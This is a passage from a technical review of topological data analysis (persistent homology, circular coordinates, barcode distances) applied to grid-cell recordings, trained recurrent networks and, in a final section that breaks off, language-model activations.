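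The fourth step lets different states have different angles. Before this step, the change along each edge is a whole number of turns, so all states have the same angle. Adding the heights spreads the change over many edges without altering the total around any loop.

For the twelve points on a circle, there are twelve edges and no triangles at r = 0.518. One valid cocycle has the value 1 on the edge from point 12 back to point 1 and 0 on the other eleven. The total around the loop has to stay at 1, and the sum of squares is smallest when every edge has the value 1/12. The heights are then 0, 1/12, 2/12 and so on up to 11/12, which gives angles from 0° to 330° in steps of 30°.

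This smoothing adds little to the running time. In a test with 50 landmark points, *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal Z-Bundles* (2018) reports 0.40 seconds for the barcode and 0.03 seconds for the smoothing.

### Angles that mislead

Uneven sampling distorts the angles. In the earlier example of a ring with 96 steps in its slow half and 4 in its fast half, the loop closes at r = 0.77. At that distance a slow state has up to 48 neighbours, while the fast half is a single chain of edges. A change of angle in the slow half therefore adds to the sum of squares on many edges, so the least-squares solution puts nearly all the change in the fast half. The states keep their order, but the slow half spans at most 5% of a full turn, or 18°, although it covers 180° of the ring.

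Spacing the states evenly along the trajectories before computing the angles avoids most of this. Some versions of the method are also designed to tolerate uneven density, including the one in *Circular Coordinates for Density-Robust Analysis* (2023). For recurrent time series, *Subsampling, aligning, and averaging to find circular coordinates in recurrent time series* (2024) combines the coordinates from several subsamples.

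The computed angle also depends on which bar is used. De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson sampled 400 noisy points from a circle and computed angles from a long bar and a short one. The angle from the long bar closely matched the true angle. The short bar came from a small gap in the data, and its angle changed mainly around that gap. This problem is visible in a histogram of the angles, where most of the states pile up at a few values.

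### Matching angles to variables

The zero point and direction of a circular coordinate are arbitrary, so the analyst looks for a match up to a shift and a reversal. If the coordinate goes round once each time the task variable does, a scatter plot of the two shows a single line that wraps around the edges. The coordinate may also go round twice, because a network that stores the orientation of a bar, for example, would return to the same state after the bar turns by 180°.

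The method can handle a large number of units. De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson applied it to 657 images of a rotating cube, each a list of 120,000 numbers, and recovered one angle that followed the cube's rotation.

If there are two long bars, the analyst can plot the two coordinates against each other. On a torus they vary independently, so the points fill the whole square. On a figure of eight, one coordinate stays nearly constant while the other changes, so the points form a cross. The plot therefore distinguishes two independent angles from two routines that share a state, and it avoids the heavy computation of H2. It doesn't fully replace H2, though, because a torus with a small patch missing also fills most of the square but encloses no cavity.

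More than one pair of coordinates can describe the same torus. If θ₁ and θ₂ describe it, so do θ₁ and θ₁ + θ₂. For a network that stores a heading and an arm angle, the analysis might therefore find one coordinate that matches the heading and another that matches neither variable. The analyst should also test sums and differences of the task variables before concluding that a coordinate represents something else.

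### The torus in grid cells

The most complete use of this method comes from neuroscience. *Grid cells* are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that each fire at many places in an animal's surroundings, and these places form a hexagonal lattice. The cells belong to *modules*, groups whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation but different offsets. When the animal moves by one lattice spacing, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate. One tile of the lattice therefore contains all the module's states, and joining its opposite edges gives a torus.

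In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) looked for this torus in recordings of 7,671 neurons from three rats. They recorded while the rats searched for food in an open arena 1.5 metres square, ran on a raised track shaped like a wheel with spokes, and slept. They identified six modules with 66 to 189 grid cells each. After they removed cells that also responded to head direction, 65 to 149 cells per module remained in the open-arena analysis.

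The researchers smoothed each cell's spikes over about 50 milliseconds and sampled the firing rates every 50 milliseconds. For the waking data, they left out periods when the rat was slow or still. They kept the 15,000 most active states, standardised the rates and reduced the data to six principal components. A density-based method then selected 1,200 states. They measured the distance between two states by how strongly the states belong to each other's neighbourhoods, as in the first step of UMAP, rather than by Euclidean distance. They then ran Ripser with coefficients modulo 47.

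*Hexagons all the way down* describes an idealised grid cell as the sum of three plane waves. Each wave needs a cosine and a sine to allow for different offsets, so the varying part of an ideal module's activity has six dimensions. Gardner and colleagues found that the torus was clearest with six components. Since the theory also predicts six, the torus is unlikely to be an artefact of that choice.

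All six modules in the open box had the bars of a torus, with one long bar in H0, two in H1 and one in H2. These bars were longer than any found in 1,000 shuffles that shifted each cell's spike train by a separate random time. Such shifts break the relations between cells, unlike shifts of strictly periodic signals, because a rat searching for food doesn't repeat its path. Gardner and colleagues still call the test a heuristic.

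The result in the open box is not very surprising by itself, because the researchers had selected cells for their periodic firing in that box, and cells with the same lattice should give a torus. The wheel-shaped track was a harder test because it distorted the lattices of individual cells, but the torus was still there. During sleep, when the rat was not moving through the environment, the torus appeared in five of the six modules in REM sleep and four in slow-wave sleep. One of the two modules that failed in slow-wave sleep had 111 cells, and the torus appeared when the researchers analysed only its 69 "bursty" cells, which they had identified from waking activity.

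### Reading position from the torus

Gardner and colleagues next computed two circular coordinates from the two long H1 bars. They extended these from the 1,200 selected states to the rest of the recording by averaging the active cells' preferred positions on the torus. When they plotted the coordinates against the rat's location, the two increased along directions 60° apart, as expected for a hexagonal lattice.

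Most cells fired at one place on the torus, and this place changed little between conditions. Between the box and the track, it moved by an average of 31.5°, compared with 135.8° when the researchers shuffled the cells' identities. The shifts between the box and sleep were similarly small.

The researchers also tested whether position on the torus or the rat's location better predicted each cell's spikes. To avoid circular reasoning, they left out the cell being predicted when decoding position on the torus, and used coordinates fitted in the other environment. Position on the torus gave better predictions in five of the six modules in both the box and the track. This is strong evidence that the coordinates describe something real about the cells, because the method found them without using the rat's location.

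The sleep recordings are the nearest equivalent of an autonomous run. A feedforward network could also produce a torus from position signals, but Gardner and colleagues argue that only continuous attractor models predict a torus that survives when those signals are reorganised, though they don't rule out a feedforward contribution. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* supports the case for an internal torus, having found one in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) found that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear, although moving spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect.

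### The ring in head-direction cells

Head-direction cells are a simpler case. Each cell fires most when the animal faces a particular direction, so the states should form a ring. Chaudhuri and co-authors found this ring with persistent homology in a 2019 paper, *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit ...*. According to Gardner and colleagues, a few dozen cells are enough to detect the ring, far fewer than they recorded for the torus.

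*Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* shows how to check what such a ring represents. It uses Isomap, a dimension-reduction method based on distances along the data, to draw the ring. During waking, the angle on the ring matched the direction of the animal's head well enough that the two gave equivalent tuning curves. In REM sleep, the angle drifts independently of the outside world, so matching it to head direction requires waking data.

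### How many cells and how much noise

Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, used simulated cells to test when detection fails. They counted a run as a success if the largest gap in bar length came after the second H1 bar. Reliably detecting the torus took about 20 grid cells with no noise and about 80 with realistic randomness in the spikes. They warn that real recordings may need substantially more cells. The recording also had to last at least 100 seconds.

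More cells could compensate for spike noise but not for too much irregularity in the lattices. Beyond a certain point, each extra cell added more irregularity than information about the torus. Detection also failed when the lattice spacing was larger than the enclosure, because the animal could not visit every part of a tile.

Random mixtures of grid cells revealed the torus about as well as the cells themselves, so an angle doesn't have to be visible in any single unit of a trained network. Grid cells combined with head-direction cells should form a torus with three angles, but when one population was much larger, the barcode showed only that population's shape. A small group of units in a trained network may therefore store an angle that doesn't appear in a barcode of the whole network.

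Kang and colleagues also used the two circular coordinates to reconstruct the animal's path in an enclosure 180 cm wide. Without spike noise, almost all reconstructions were within 4 cm of the true path on average, after the researchers shifted, rotated, reflected or rescaled them to fit. They regard this as important evidence because many other shapes, such as a sphere with two loops attached at a point, have the same Betti numbers as a torus. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* describes another way to exclude such shapes. If the states form a surface that is two-dimensional everywhere, has no edge and has two sides, its homology is enough to identify it. The sphere with loops is not such a surface, because the loops are one-dimensional.

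### Software

Ripser can return the cocycles for step 1 along with the barcode, and Gardner and colleagues did the smoothing with a standard least-squares routine. The CANNs toolkit, by He and colleagues, now combines these steps in a program called the Attractor Structure Analyzer. The program takes either spike trains or a table of activity, computes the barcode, runs a shuffle test, finds the circular coordinates and plots them over physical space. When He and colleagues tested it on real grid-cell recordings, the results were consistent with the torus that Gardner and colleagues had found.

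The toolkit should accept a table of hidden states from a trained network, because the table has the same form as one of neural activity. The toolkit can also search for fixed points and slow points, but this requires the network's equations. Other packages, such as gudhi and giotto, offer more types of complex but take longer to compute an ordinary Vietoris–Rips barcode.

### Networks that learn to track position

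*Path integration* means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. It is a good test for trained networks because the input, velocity, contains no torus that the network could copy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, trained networks of 4,096 units to do this in a simulated square arena 220 cm wide. Each network received its starting position and then only velocities, and had to predict the activity of 512 simulated place cells, each of which responds to one location.

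The state followed the rule

r(t+1) = (1 − α) r(t) + α φ(W r(t) + V v(t))

where v(t) is the velocity and φ replaces negative values with zero. With α = 1 the network is an ordinary recurrent network. A smaller α adds a leak, so that each unit keeps part of its previous activity. The main comparison used α = 0.95.

The leak made the units' activity more regular. Zhang and colleagues used a grid score that is higher for more hexagonal patterns, and the ordinary network averaged 0.334. The score was higher than this for α between 0.6 and 1, and lower for smaller values. With slight noise in the velocity, the score peaked at 0.50. Tracking improved less. On example paths of 20 steps, the average position error was 5.05 cm with the leak and 5.50 cm without it.

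To compute the barcode, Zhang and colleagues divided the arena into squares 4.4 cm wide and averaged each unit's activity within each square. They took the central part of the arena, reduced the data to seven principal components and used cosine distance. The leaky network had one long H0 bar and several H1 and H2 bars that stood out from shuffled data. Its H1 and H2 bars were clearer and longer than the ordinary network's.

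This doesn't identify a torus, because the researchers don't report the two long H1 bars and one long H2 bar that a torus should produce. Their comparison between networks averages the three longest finite bars in each dimension, but a torus has only two loops and one cavity, so the averages include at least one accidental H1 bar and two accidental H2 bars. Separate projections of the activity along three directions give better evidence of periodicity. According to the text, the leaky network has a clear hole in all three projections and the ordinary network in only one, although the figure caption describes three distinct rings in both.

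### Whether the torus is an attractor

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network learned "stable torus attractors", but their barcode can't support this because it comes from activity averaged by location. Each square of the arena contributes one point, so the point cloud shows how average activity depends on position. The points form a torus if that activity repeats in two directions, and usually a bent sheet with no holes if it doesn't repeat. In effect, the barcode tests for the same repetition as the grid score.

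Averaging also removes the dynamics, because a network may reach the same location in different states depending on the path it took, and the average hides these differences. A lookup table that mapped true position to the same average activity would give exactly the same barcode, even though it has no internal state. Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, computed their barcodes from individual moments.

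The tracking results show that the network stores its position, since it receives only velocities after the start. But this doesn't require an attractor, because a network could add up its inputs accurately without ever correcting a disturbance to its state.

A direct test would be to set the velocity to zero, push the state slightly off the suspected torus and let the network run. If the torus is an attractor, the state should return to it. If it is a *continuous* attractor, the state should also stay near where it returned instead of drifting to one of a few preferred positions. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a run. A barcode computed from its individual states would be much more relevant to their claim than one computed from averaged activity.

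### Does the task produce the grid?

Even a clear torus would not explain why the network learned it. One view is that hexagonal codes arise because they are good for path integration. Zhang and colleagues build on a theory by Ben Sorscher and co-workers, in which grids emerge in networks trained for this task, provided that activity can't be negative and the place-cell signals have a centre–surround shape, with excitation in the middle and inhibition around it.

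The second constraint is the choice of training target, which partly builds in the repeating pattern before the network has learned anything about movement. In Zhang and colleagues' network, each place cell's target is a bump 20 cm wide minus a bump 40 cm wide. The subtraction removes slow variation across the arena, while the width of the narrower bump limits fast variation. Ignoring the walls, the remaining signal is strongest at a wavelength of about 130 cm, whereas a single bump has no such preferred wavelength.

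Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete made this criticism in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), arguing that grid-like results may owe more to such implementation choices than to the task. Their view is supported by long short-term memory networks, mentioned by Zhang and colleagues, that perform navigation tasks without explicit hexagonal patterns, which suggests that tracking position doesn't by itself require a grid. Zhang and colleagues also list the use of place cells as training targets among the simplifications of their own model.

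The leak is also a design choice, and it changed the grid score much more than it changed the tracking error. An analyst who finds a torus in a position-tracking network could retrain it with single-bump targets and compare networks that track equally well. If the torus disappears, it came from the original targets rather than from the need to track position.

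## Comparing a trained network with the system it learned and with other networks

A position-tracking network has to form its own torus, but a network trained to forecast learns from a system whose shape the analyst may already know. The analyst can compute one barcode from the source system and another from the network, then measure the distance between them. The analyst can compare two networks in the same way.

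### Bottleneck and Wasserstein distances

The bottleneck distance pairs the bars of two barcodes so that the largest mismatch is as small as possible, and it keeps only that mismatch. The *Wasserstein distance* adds the mismatches together. Its general form is

W_p = (sum of mismatchᵖ)^(1/p)

for the pairing that makes the sum smallest. With p = 1 it is a plain sum. As p grows, the largest mismatch dominates, and in the limit W_p becomes the bottleneck distance.

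Suppose the source has two H1 bars, and the network has two similar bars and a short accidental one. The best pairing is:

| Source bar | Network bar | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 1.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.20 |
| none | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.05 |

The bottleneck distance is 0.20 and W₁ is 0.35. If the network had twenty of these short, accidental bars instead of one, the bottleneck distance would still be 0.20, but W₁ would rise to 1.30, with 1.00 of that coming from the accidental bars.

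The Wasserstein distance is the better choice when many bars change a little, but it grows with the number of states in the sample. A small displacement of every state can shift every short bar, so no version of the stability theorem bounds W₁ independently of the number of states. A fair comparison therefore requires at least that the clouds contain the same number of states.

Programs also differ in how they measure a mismatch. Some use the straight-line distance between points in the persistence diagram, so the mismatch for an unpaired bar is its length divided by √2 instead of half its length.

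### Putting both clouds on the same scale

The states of a tanh network lie between −1 and 1 on every axis, while the x-coordinate of the Lorenz system runs from about −20 to 20. Comparing their barcodes directly would mostly measure this difference in size.

The bottleneck distance between two rings of different sizes can be as large as the distance between a ring and a cloud with no loop. For example, one ring has a bar from 0.2 to 1.73, and a copy twice as large has a bar from 0.4 to 3.46. Pairing the two bars gives a mismatch of 1.73, while leaving both unpaired gives 1.53, half the length of the longer bar. The bottleneck distance is the smaller value, 1.53, which is also the distance from the large ring to a cloud with no loop.

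Dividing all distances by a measure of the cloud's size removes this problem. The largest distance between two states is the simplest choice, but a single outlier can change it, so the median distance is usually safer. Spacing the states evenly before computing the median keeps the slow stretches of a trajectory from having too much influence.

Rescaling by a single factor can't undo uneven stretching. A network that turns a circle into an ellipse preserves the circle's topology, but the two barcodes still differ after rescaling. The barcode distance will rarely be zero even for a correct copy, so the analyst needs a baseline. Comparing the barcodes of two separate recordings of the source system, with the same number of states, shows how much distance sampling alone produces.

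Gilpin (2020), in *Deep reconstruction of strange attractors from time series*, set the other end of the scale with a null attractor that has no salient features. The measure is the Wasserstein distance between the reconstruction and the true attractor, divided by the distance between the reconstruction and the null. A ratio near 1 means the reconstruction is about as far from the true attractor as it is from the null.

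### The Lorenz attractor in an echo state network

Hart and colleagues tested their embedding theory on a 300-unit echo state network that received only the x-coordinate of the Lorenz system. After fitting the readout, they used Ripser to compute H1 for the Lorenz trajectory, the network's driven states and its states in an autonomous closed-loop run.

The Lorenz attractor resembles a figure of eight at a coarse scale, so two loops were expected. All three persistence diagrams had two points well above the diagonal.

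Training leaves the driven states unchanged, so this result can't show any effect of training on them. The result does suggest that the theory holds beyond its stated conditions. Hart and colleagues' theorem requires the recurrent matrix's largest stretching factor to be below 1. They scaled the matrix to a *spectral radius* of 1, meaning that its largest eigenvalue has size 1, so its largest stretching factor was at least 1.

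The choice of x as the input also mattered. The Lorenz equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, which swaps the two wings. Because z is the same at mirrored points, a synchronised network that received only z would map each mirrored pair to a single state. Its states should then form one loop instead of two, however large the network was.

The autonomous run is the real test of training. The network passed, but the homological evidence is weak. Hart and colleagues compared the persistence diagrams by eye and did not report a distance between them. They also tuned the settings by hand until the autonomous run looked like the driven one, so some of the agreement comes from how they chose the settings.

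Two loops don't imply chaos, either. A periodic orbit that goes round each wing once comes close to itself in the middle, and at distances larger than that gap it gives the same two bars. The paper's *Lyapunov exponents*, which measure the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate, rule out such an orbit more convincingly. A stable periodic orbit has no positive exponent, but the network's two largest exponents agreed well with the Lorenz values of about 0.91 and 0. The third, which should be −14.57, had a significant error.

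Hart and colleagues also found a fixed point of the autonomous network in the middle of one wing. Three of its 300 eigenvalues appear to match those of the Lorenz system's own fixed point, although the training data contained no fixed points. This is good evidence that the network learned something about the flow around the attractor as well as on it.

A driven network may hold more than one copy of its driver. Hart (2021) proved in *Reservoir Computing with Dynamical Systems* that if a network forgets its starting state only within separate regions of its state space, it can synchronise with its driver differently in each region. An analyst who starts every run from the same state would see only one of these copies. Pooling runs from many starting states could reveal the others as extra components in H0.

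### Networks that get the topology wrong

Training sometimes distorts the shape of the source system. In *The structure of reconstructed flows in latent spaces*, Uribarri and Mindlin (2020) counted how often this happened in 60 autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Each input was 256 successive values of one variable from the Rössler system, whose chaotic attractor is roughly a folded band around one hole. The middle layer had three units, so it mapped each input to a point in three dimensions.

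Uribarri and Mindlin chose three nearly periodic stretches of the trajectory and, instead of using barcodes, calculated how many times each winds round the others before and after compression. After the first pass through the training data, all 60 networks gave wrong winding counts. After 90 passes, 53 gave the right counts, and 90 further passes corrected none of the other seven.

Reconstruction error didn't identify the faulty networks, some of which had a much lower error than some networks with the correct topology. The problem also occurred at two other settings of the equations, where seven of 40 networks had the wrong topology. With 5% noise in the input, three of 20 did.

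The faults seem to occur where the reconstructed flow passes through itself. For each network, Uribarri and Mindlin compared the direction of motion at 25,000 points with that of neighbouring trajectories and examined the 50 points where the directions differed most. At these points, the median cosine of the angle between the directions was 0.93 in the correct networks and 0.79 in the faulty ones. Neighbouring points that move in different directions probably represent different states of the source that the middle layer has placed close together.

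A barcode might well not show this kind of fault. When one strand of the band passes through another, the winding count changes, but the band can still surround a single hole. Equal Betti numbers are therefore a weaker result than equal winding counts, at least in three dimensions.

These autoencoders carry no state from one window to the next. In *Dynamical time series embeddings in recurrent neural networks*, Uribarri and Mindlin (2022) trained recurrent networks (long short-term memory networks) to predict a chaotic series from a single variable. They found that "under certain conditions" the inner state is topologically equivalent to the original attractor. *Smooth embeddings in contracting recurrent networks driven by regular dynamics* (O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella, 2026), a theoretical synthesis, says that such preservation often happens in networks trained for prediction. Larger experiments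 are needed to establish how often it happens and under which conditions.

### Using states that come in pairs

When a source system drives a network, each network state is paired with the source's state at the same moment. A barcode discards this pairing, but Gilpin describes a measure that keeps it.

For each state, the measure counts how many of the k nearest neighbours in the source are also among the k nearest in the reconstruction. The count is k for a perfect reconstruction and averages k²/N for a random arrangement of N states, which is 0.5 for 50 neighbours among 5,000 states. Gilpin adds up the counts over all values of k and rescales the total between these two limits. A fold places unrelated states next to each other, which lowers the overlap even if the number of holes stays the same. This measure could therefore detect faults that a barcode misses.

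Gilpin used it alongside the topological ratio, forecasting accuracy and several other measures to evaluate autoencoders with ten middle units. Each autoencoder received one coordinate of a system, such as the Lorenz attractor, a quasiperiodic torus or a real double pendulum. Gilpin's main innovation was a penalty on *false neighbours*, points that seem close only because a dimension is missing. Autoencoders with the penalty matched or outperformed the alternatives on various measures and systems, and nearly always improved on the same autoencoders without it.

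Two networks driven by the same inputs have paired states, so the neighbour count works between them too. It doesn't work for long autonomous runs of a chaotic forecaster, because the network and the source soon reach unrelated parts of the attractor. Comparing barcodes is more useful there, since it needs only the two sets of states.

### A sweep of 14,553 trained networks

*Exp 3B*, a public dataset of trained networks, is large enough to show how often different designs preserve the topology of their source. It contains every combination of the following:

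- **Seven architectures:** plain recurrent networks, two gated designs (GRU and LSTM), echo state networks, transformers, and two newer sequence models called Mamba and RWKV.
- **Seven tasks:** a circle, a torus, a torus with three angles, the circle and the two-angle torus seen through a single number, the Lorenz system, and a four-dimensional system named after Qi.
- **Nine widths, three depths and 11 random seeds:** widths run from 3 to 512 units and depths from one to four layers.

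For each network, the dataset includes measurements of how faithfully the hidden states reproduce the driving system. These are based on persistent homology and on Gauss linking integrals, which describe how curves wind around each other. Other files cover colliding states, convergence from different starting states and transfer to other tasks. The dataset's description gives no results but lists an accompanying manuscript, *Topological reconstruction in trained recurrent operators*, as forthcoming.

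The design can help answer several questions that smaller experiments left open. According to embedding theory, a torus needs at least five units, and the dataset includes networks with 3, 5 and 8. The echo state networks can serve as a control because their recurrent weights stay random. If they preserve the source as often as trained networks of the same width, training the recurrent weights probably adds little. There are also enough seeds for a randomisation test to give very small p-values, since 22 networks can be divided into two groups of 11 in 352,716 ways.

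The linking results may depend on the projection used, because closed curves can link only in three dimensions and wider networks must first be projected down to three. The transformer results also depend on which activations count as the state, because a transformer computes from its earlier inputs instead of carrying a state of fixed size.

### Low error with the wrong attractor, and the reverse

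Uribarri and Mindlin's autoencoders show that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee the right topology. Low forecasting error doesn't guarantee it either. Training usually minimises the error over states the source visits. In a closed loop, the network's small errors push it into regions where it had no training data. If the errors grow there, the network can predict accurately for a while and still end up at a fixed point or on a limit cycle.

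For example, in *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing*, Zaman, Khan and de Jong (2026) compared three wiring schemes for networks of coupled oscillators with a trained readout. The source was a chaotic system with three variables and no equilibria, the continuous-time counterpart of fixed points. They tested each scheme at the same 420 combinations of coupling and input strength. In one scheme, the *modified ring*, they altered one oscillator's equation so that the network could have no equilibria.

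A short-term prediction counted as a failure if its normalised squared error over the first 800 samples was at least 0.3. The long-term criteria were whether the largest Lyapunov exponent was close to the true value of 0.028 and whether the trajectory visited each region about as often as the source did.

| Wiring | Short-term failures | Chaotic attractors kept after screening | Kept attractors that met both long-run criteria |
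|---|---|---|---|
| All to all | 223 | 33 | 1 |
| Ring | 75 | 86 | 14 |
| Modified ring | 83 | 144 | 47 |

In the all-to-all network, one band of settings gave accurate short-term predictions but settled on limit cycles instead of chaos. The short-term and long-run criteria also disagree, though less sharply, about the two rings. The modified ring failed slightly more often in the short term than the other ring but produced more than three times as many attractors with the right long-run behaviour.

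The screening may explain part of that difference. Zaman and colleagues were looking for *hidden* attractors, which trajectories starting near an equilibrium never reach, and they removed any attractor that such a trajectory did reach. The modified ring has no equilibria, so it lost no attractors to this screening, while the ordinary ring may have lost some accurate ones. The results also come from a single source system, and none of the criteria is topological. A barcode might not have done better, though, because if the chaotic attractor is a band around one hole, a limit cycle with the same hole has the same Betti numbers.

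In a chaotic system, even a model with the right attractor eventually predicts the state poorly, because small errors grow. Errors in the Lorenz system grow on average like e^(0.9t), so an error of 0.001 reaches 1 after about 7.6 time units. A perfect copy of the equations, started 0.001 away from the true state, would soon make useless predictions while staying on the right attractor.

A network can have the right barcode and still forecast badly, even when the system is periodic rather than chaotic. If the network goes round the correct ring 1% too fast, it is half a lap ahead after 50 laps, and its forecasts are then as wrong as they can be. For a network used for forecasting, the analyst should therefore report the error over a stated time span as well as the barcode of a long closed-loop run.

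### Turning a barcode into a fixed list of numbers

Distances compare two barcodes at a time. Sorting hundreds of networks, or plotting a change during training, is easier with a list of numbers that has the same length for every network. The number of bars varies from one barcode to another, but four common summaries turn any barcode into a list of fixed length.

| Summary | How to compute it | What to watch for |
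|---|---|---|
| Betti curve | Count the bars that contain r, for each r on a grid | The area under it is the total length of the bars, so many short bars can outweigh a long one |
| Persistence landscape | Draw a tent over each bar, half as high as the bar is long, and record the highest tent at each r, then the second highest, and so on | Short bars contribute little to the top layers |
| Persistence image | Plot persistence against birth, replace each point with a blurred spot that is brighter for longer bars, and add up the brightness in each pixel | The analyst has to choose the blur and the weighting |
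| Persistence entropy | Divide each length by the total to get shares p, then compute −Σ p ln p | It is a single number and depends strongly on short bars |

The source barcode in the earlier example had bars of length 1.0 and 0.8. Their shares of the total length are 0.56 and 0.44, so the barcode's entropy is 0.69. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of bars, which is 2.0 here. Adding twenty accidental bars of length 0.1 raises the entropy to 2.59 and the effective number to 13.4.

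One advantage of entropy over the curves, landscapes and images is that it doesn't change when all distances are doubled. The other three do, so they need rescaled data and the same grid for every network.

### Sorting simulated networks by regime

*Topological exploration of artificial neuronal network dynamics* (Bardin, Spreemann and Hess, 2019) uses Betti curves to recognise different patterns of activity in simulated spiking networks. Each network had 2,500 randomly connected neurons and was not trained. Depending on the strength of inhibition and outside input, the neurons fired in synchrony or independently, regularly or irregularly, or alternated between silence and bursts. The researchers inspected each simulation and assigned it to one of four such regimes.

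Here the points are neurons, not states. The distance between two neurons depends on how dissimilar their spikes are, which the researchers measured in three ways. A loop would mean that the neurons form a ring in which each fires much like its neighbours. The researchers extracted 12 numbers, such as areas and maxima, from the H0 and H1 curves and chose six that separated the regimes visually. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on these six.

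The researchers built three versions of the network, with different connection densities, connection strengths and delays. The classifier was always right on held-out simulations of the version it had learned from. On the other versions, its accuracy ranged from 87% to 99% and averaged about 94%. Average accuracy over all the tests was 97% with the selected features, but fell to between 79% and 92% when the researchers used only one of the three distances.

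The perfect scores are limited evidence of accuracy because each test set had only 24 to 28 simulations, so a true error rate of about 10% could still produce no mistakes. The researchers also ran every setting ten times and held out simulations at random, so the training set included runs with the same setting as nearly every test simulation. Accuracy on the other versions is better evidence that the features capture something general, although the researchers left out simulations in regimes that the training version lacked.

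It is less clear that the classifier needed topology. Bardin and colleagues emphasise that their features take account of relations among three neurons at a time, but three of the six selected features are areas under H0 curves. Apart from a constant, such an area is the total length of the shortest network of links that connects all the points, which can be computed from pairwise distances alone. Bardin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test simpler features. A classifier trained on the average dissimilarity between neurons would be an obvious comparison.

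### Following a network's weights during training

*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, 2026) includes the kind of comparison that Bardin and colleagues left out. To test whether the topology of a network's weights shows what the network is learning, Gogulapati trained a feedforward network to classify small images of clothing under three conditions: correct labels, randomly shuffled labels that stayed fixed, and labels reshuffled before every pass through the data. Each condition had five random seeds, for a total of 15 networks.

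In this study, each point is the vector of weights entering one neuron. Gogulapati took up to 128 neurons from each of the five hidden layers and computed H0 and H1 at 22 stages of training. One version of the analysis used the raw weights, and the other rescaled each vector to length 1 so that only its direction counted.

Correct labels seemed to produce more persistent loops. In the middle hidden layer, with rescaled weights, the total length of the H1 bars averaged 4.36 over training with correct labels, 2.74 with fixed random labels and 2.58 with changing ones. The total was higher with correct labels in all five seeds. However, with only five seeds, the test that Gogulapati used can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, and the p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 0.44.

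The effect also depended on the layer and the scaling. In the next layer, the averages for correct and fixed random labels were nearly equal, at 5.22 and 5.13. Without rescaling, the middle layer's value was about 12 times as high for correct labels as for either kind of random label, compared with 1.6 to 1.7 times with rescaling. Much of the apparent topological difference could therefore come from the sizes of the weights.

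Gogulapati then used two sets of features to test whether the first five passes through the data were enough to identify the condition. One set came from the barcodes and included landscapes, entropy and areas under Betti curves. The other contained simpler measurements, such as training loss, weight sizes, distances between neurons and leading singular values.

| Features | Number of features | Average accuracy |
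|---|---|---|
| Topological | 1,090 | 60.0% |
| Simpler measurements | 94 | 66.7% |
| Both | 1,184 | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 33.3%. The two sets differ by one network out of 15, which doesn't show that the simpler measurements are better. But adding topology to them didn't improve accuracy, and topology took considerably more work to compute. With only 12 training examples for more than a thousand features, the classifier may have missed a real effect.

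The Wasserstein distance between successive stages didn't clearly separate the conditions either. Of the 26,100 planned comparisons between stages, conditions or seeds, Gogulapati skipped 282 because a diagram had more than 400 bars. All the skipped comparisons involved the starting weights or the first two passes through the data, which partly overlap with the period used for the early classification.

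Weights are poorly suited to this comparison because two networks that behave identically can have different barcodes. In a network whose units replace negative values with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and offset and halving its outgoing weights changes the distances between points without affecting the output. Each point here is a neuron's list of incoming weights. Rescaling each list to length 1 corrects the distortion for the neuron itself but not for the next layer, where one coordinate of every list has halved.

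Hidden states recorded on the same inputs at every stage of training are closer to what the network does. Uribarri and Mindlin tracked their autoencoders this way, and in one network the winding counts became correct after 29 passes through the data and stayed correct. For a recurrent network, an analyst could compute the barcode of the states at each stage and plot its distance from the source's barcode alongside the training error. The plot would show whether the topology settles before the error does, and whether later training ever damages the topology.

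## Applying the method to language models

Unlike most of the networks discussed so far, most language models don't carry a state of fixed size from one step to the next, so an analyst first has to decide which activations to treat as states and which sequence to treat as a trajectory.

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which represent each token as a vector, often with several thousand entries, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's vector using that vector and those of earlier tokens.

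### Four things called a trajectory

| Sequence | What happens at each step | Does the same rule apply each time? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of a text | The model reads another token | Yes in an LSTM. In a transformer, only if the state includes everything stored for earlier tokens |
| Layers | The next layer transforms the vectors | No, because each layer has its own weights |
| Iterations of a model that reuses its layers | The same block of layers runs again | Yes |
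| Generated reasoning steps | The model writes another step | Yes for the whole text, but not for a separate summary of each step |

An LSTM applies the same update rule at every token, so it is strictly a dynamical system, driven by its input. In a transformer, the vector for one token in one layer is not a state, because the next token's vector also depends on stored information about all the earlier tokens. If all that stored information is treated as the state, the transformer also has a fixed update rule, but its state grows with every token. The system can therefore never return to an earlier state, so it has no limit cycles.

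Each layer applies a different rule, and a model with 32 layers stops after 32 steps, so the term "attractor" has no clear meaning across layers.

A *recurrent-depth model*, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token, fits the method best. If e is the encoded prompt and F is the block, then

s(i+1) = F(s(i), e)

and the prompt stays fixed, so this is an autonomous run with constant input. The state s contains a vector for every token in the prompt, so the last token's vector is only a projection of it.

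Short runs can also give misleading results. Suppose the state spirals towards a fixed point, taking eight iterations per lap, and the radius shrinks by 5% with each iteration. The first ten states surround an empty middle and give a clear H1 bar, although the orbit converges to a single point. The analyst should therefore record many laps and drop the transient before calling the result a latent orbit.

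### One point cloud per sentence

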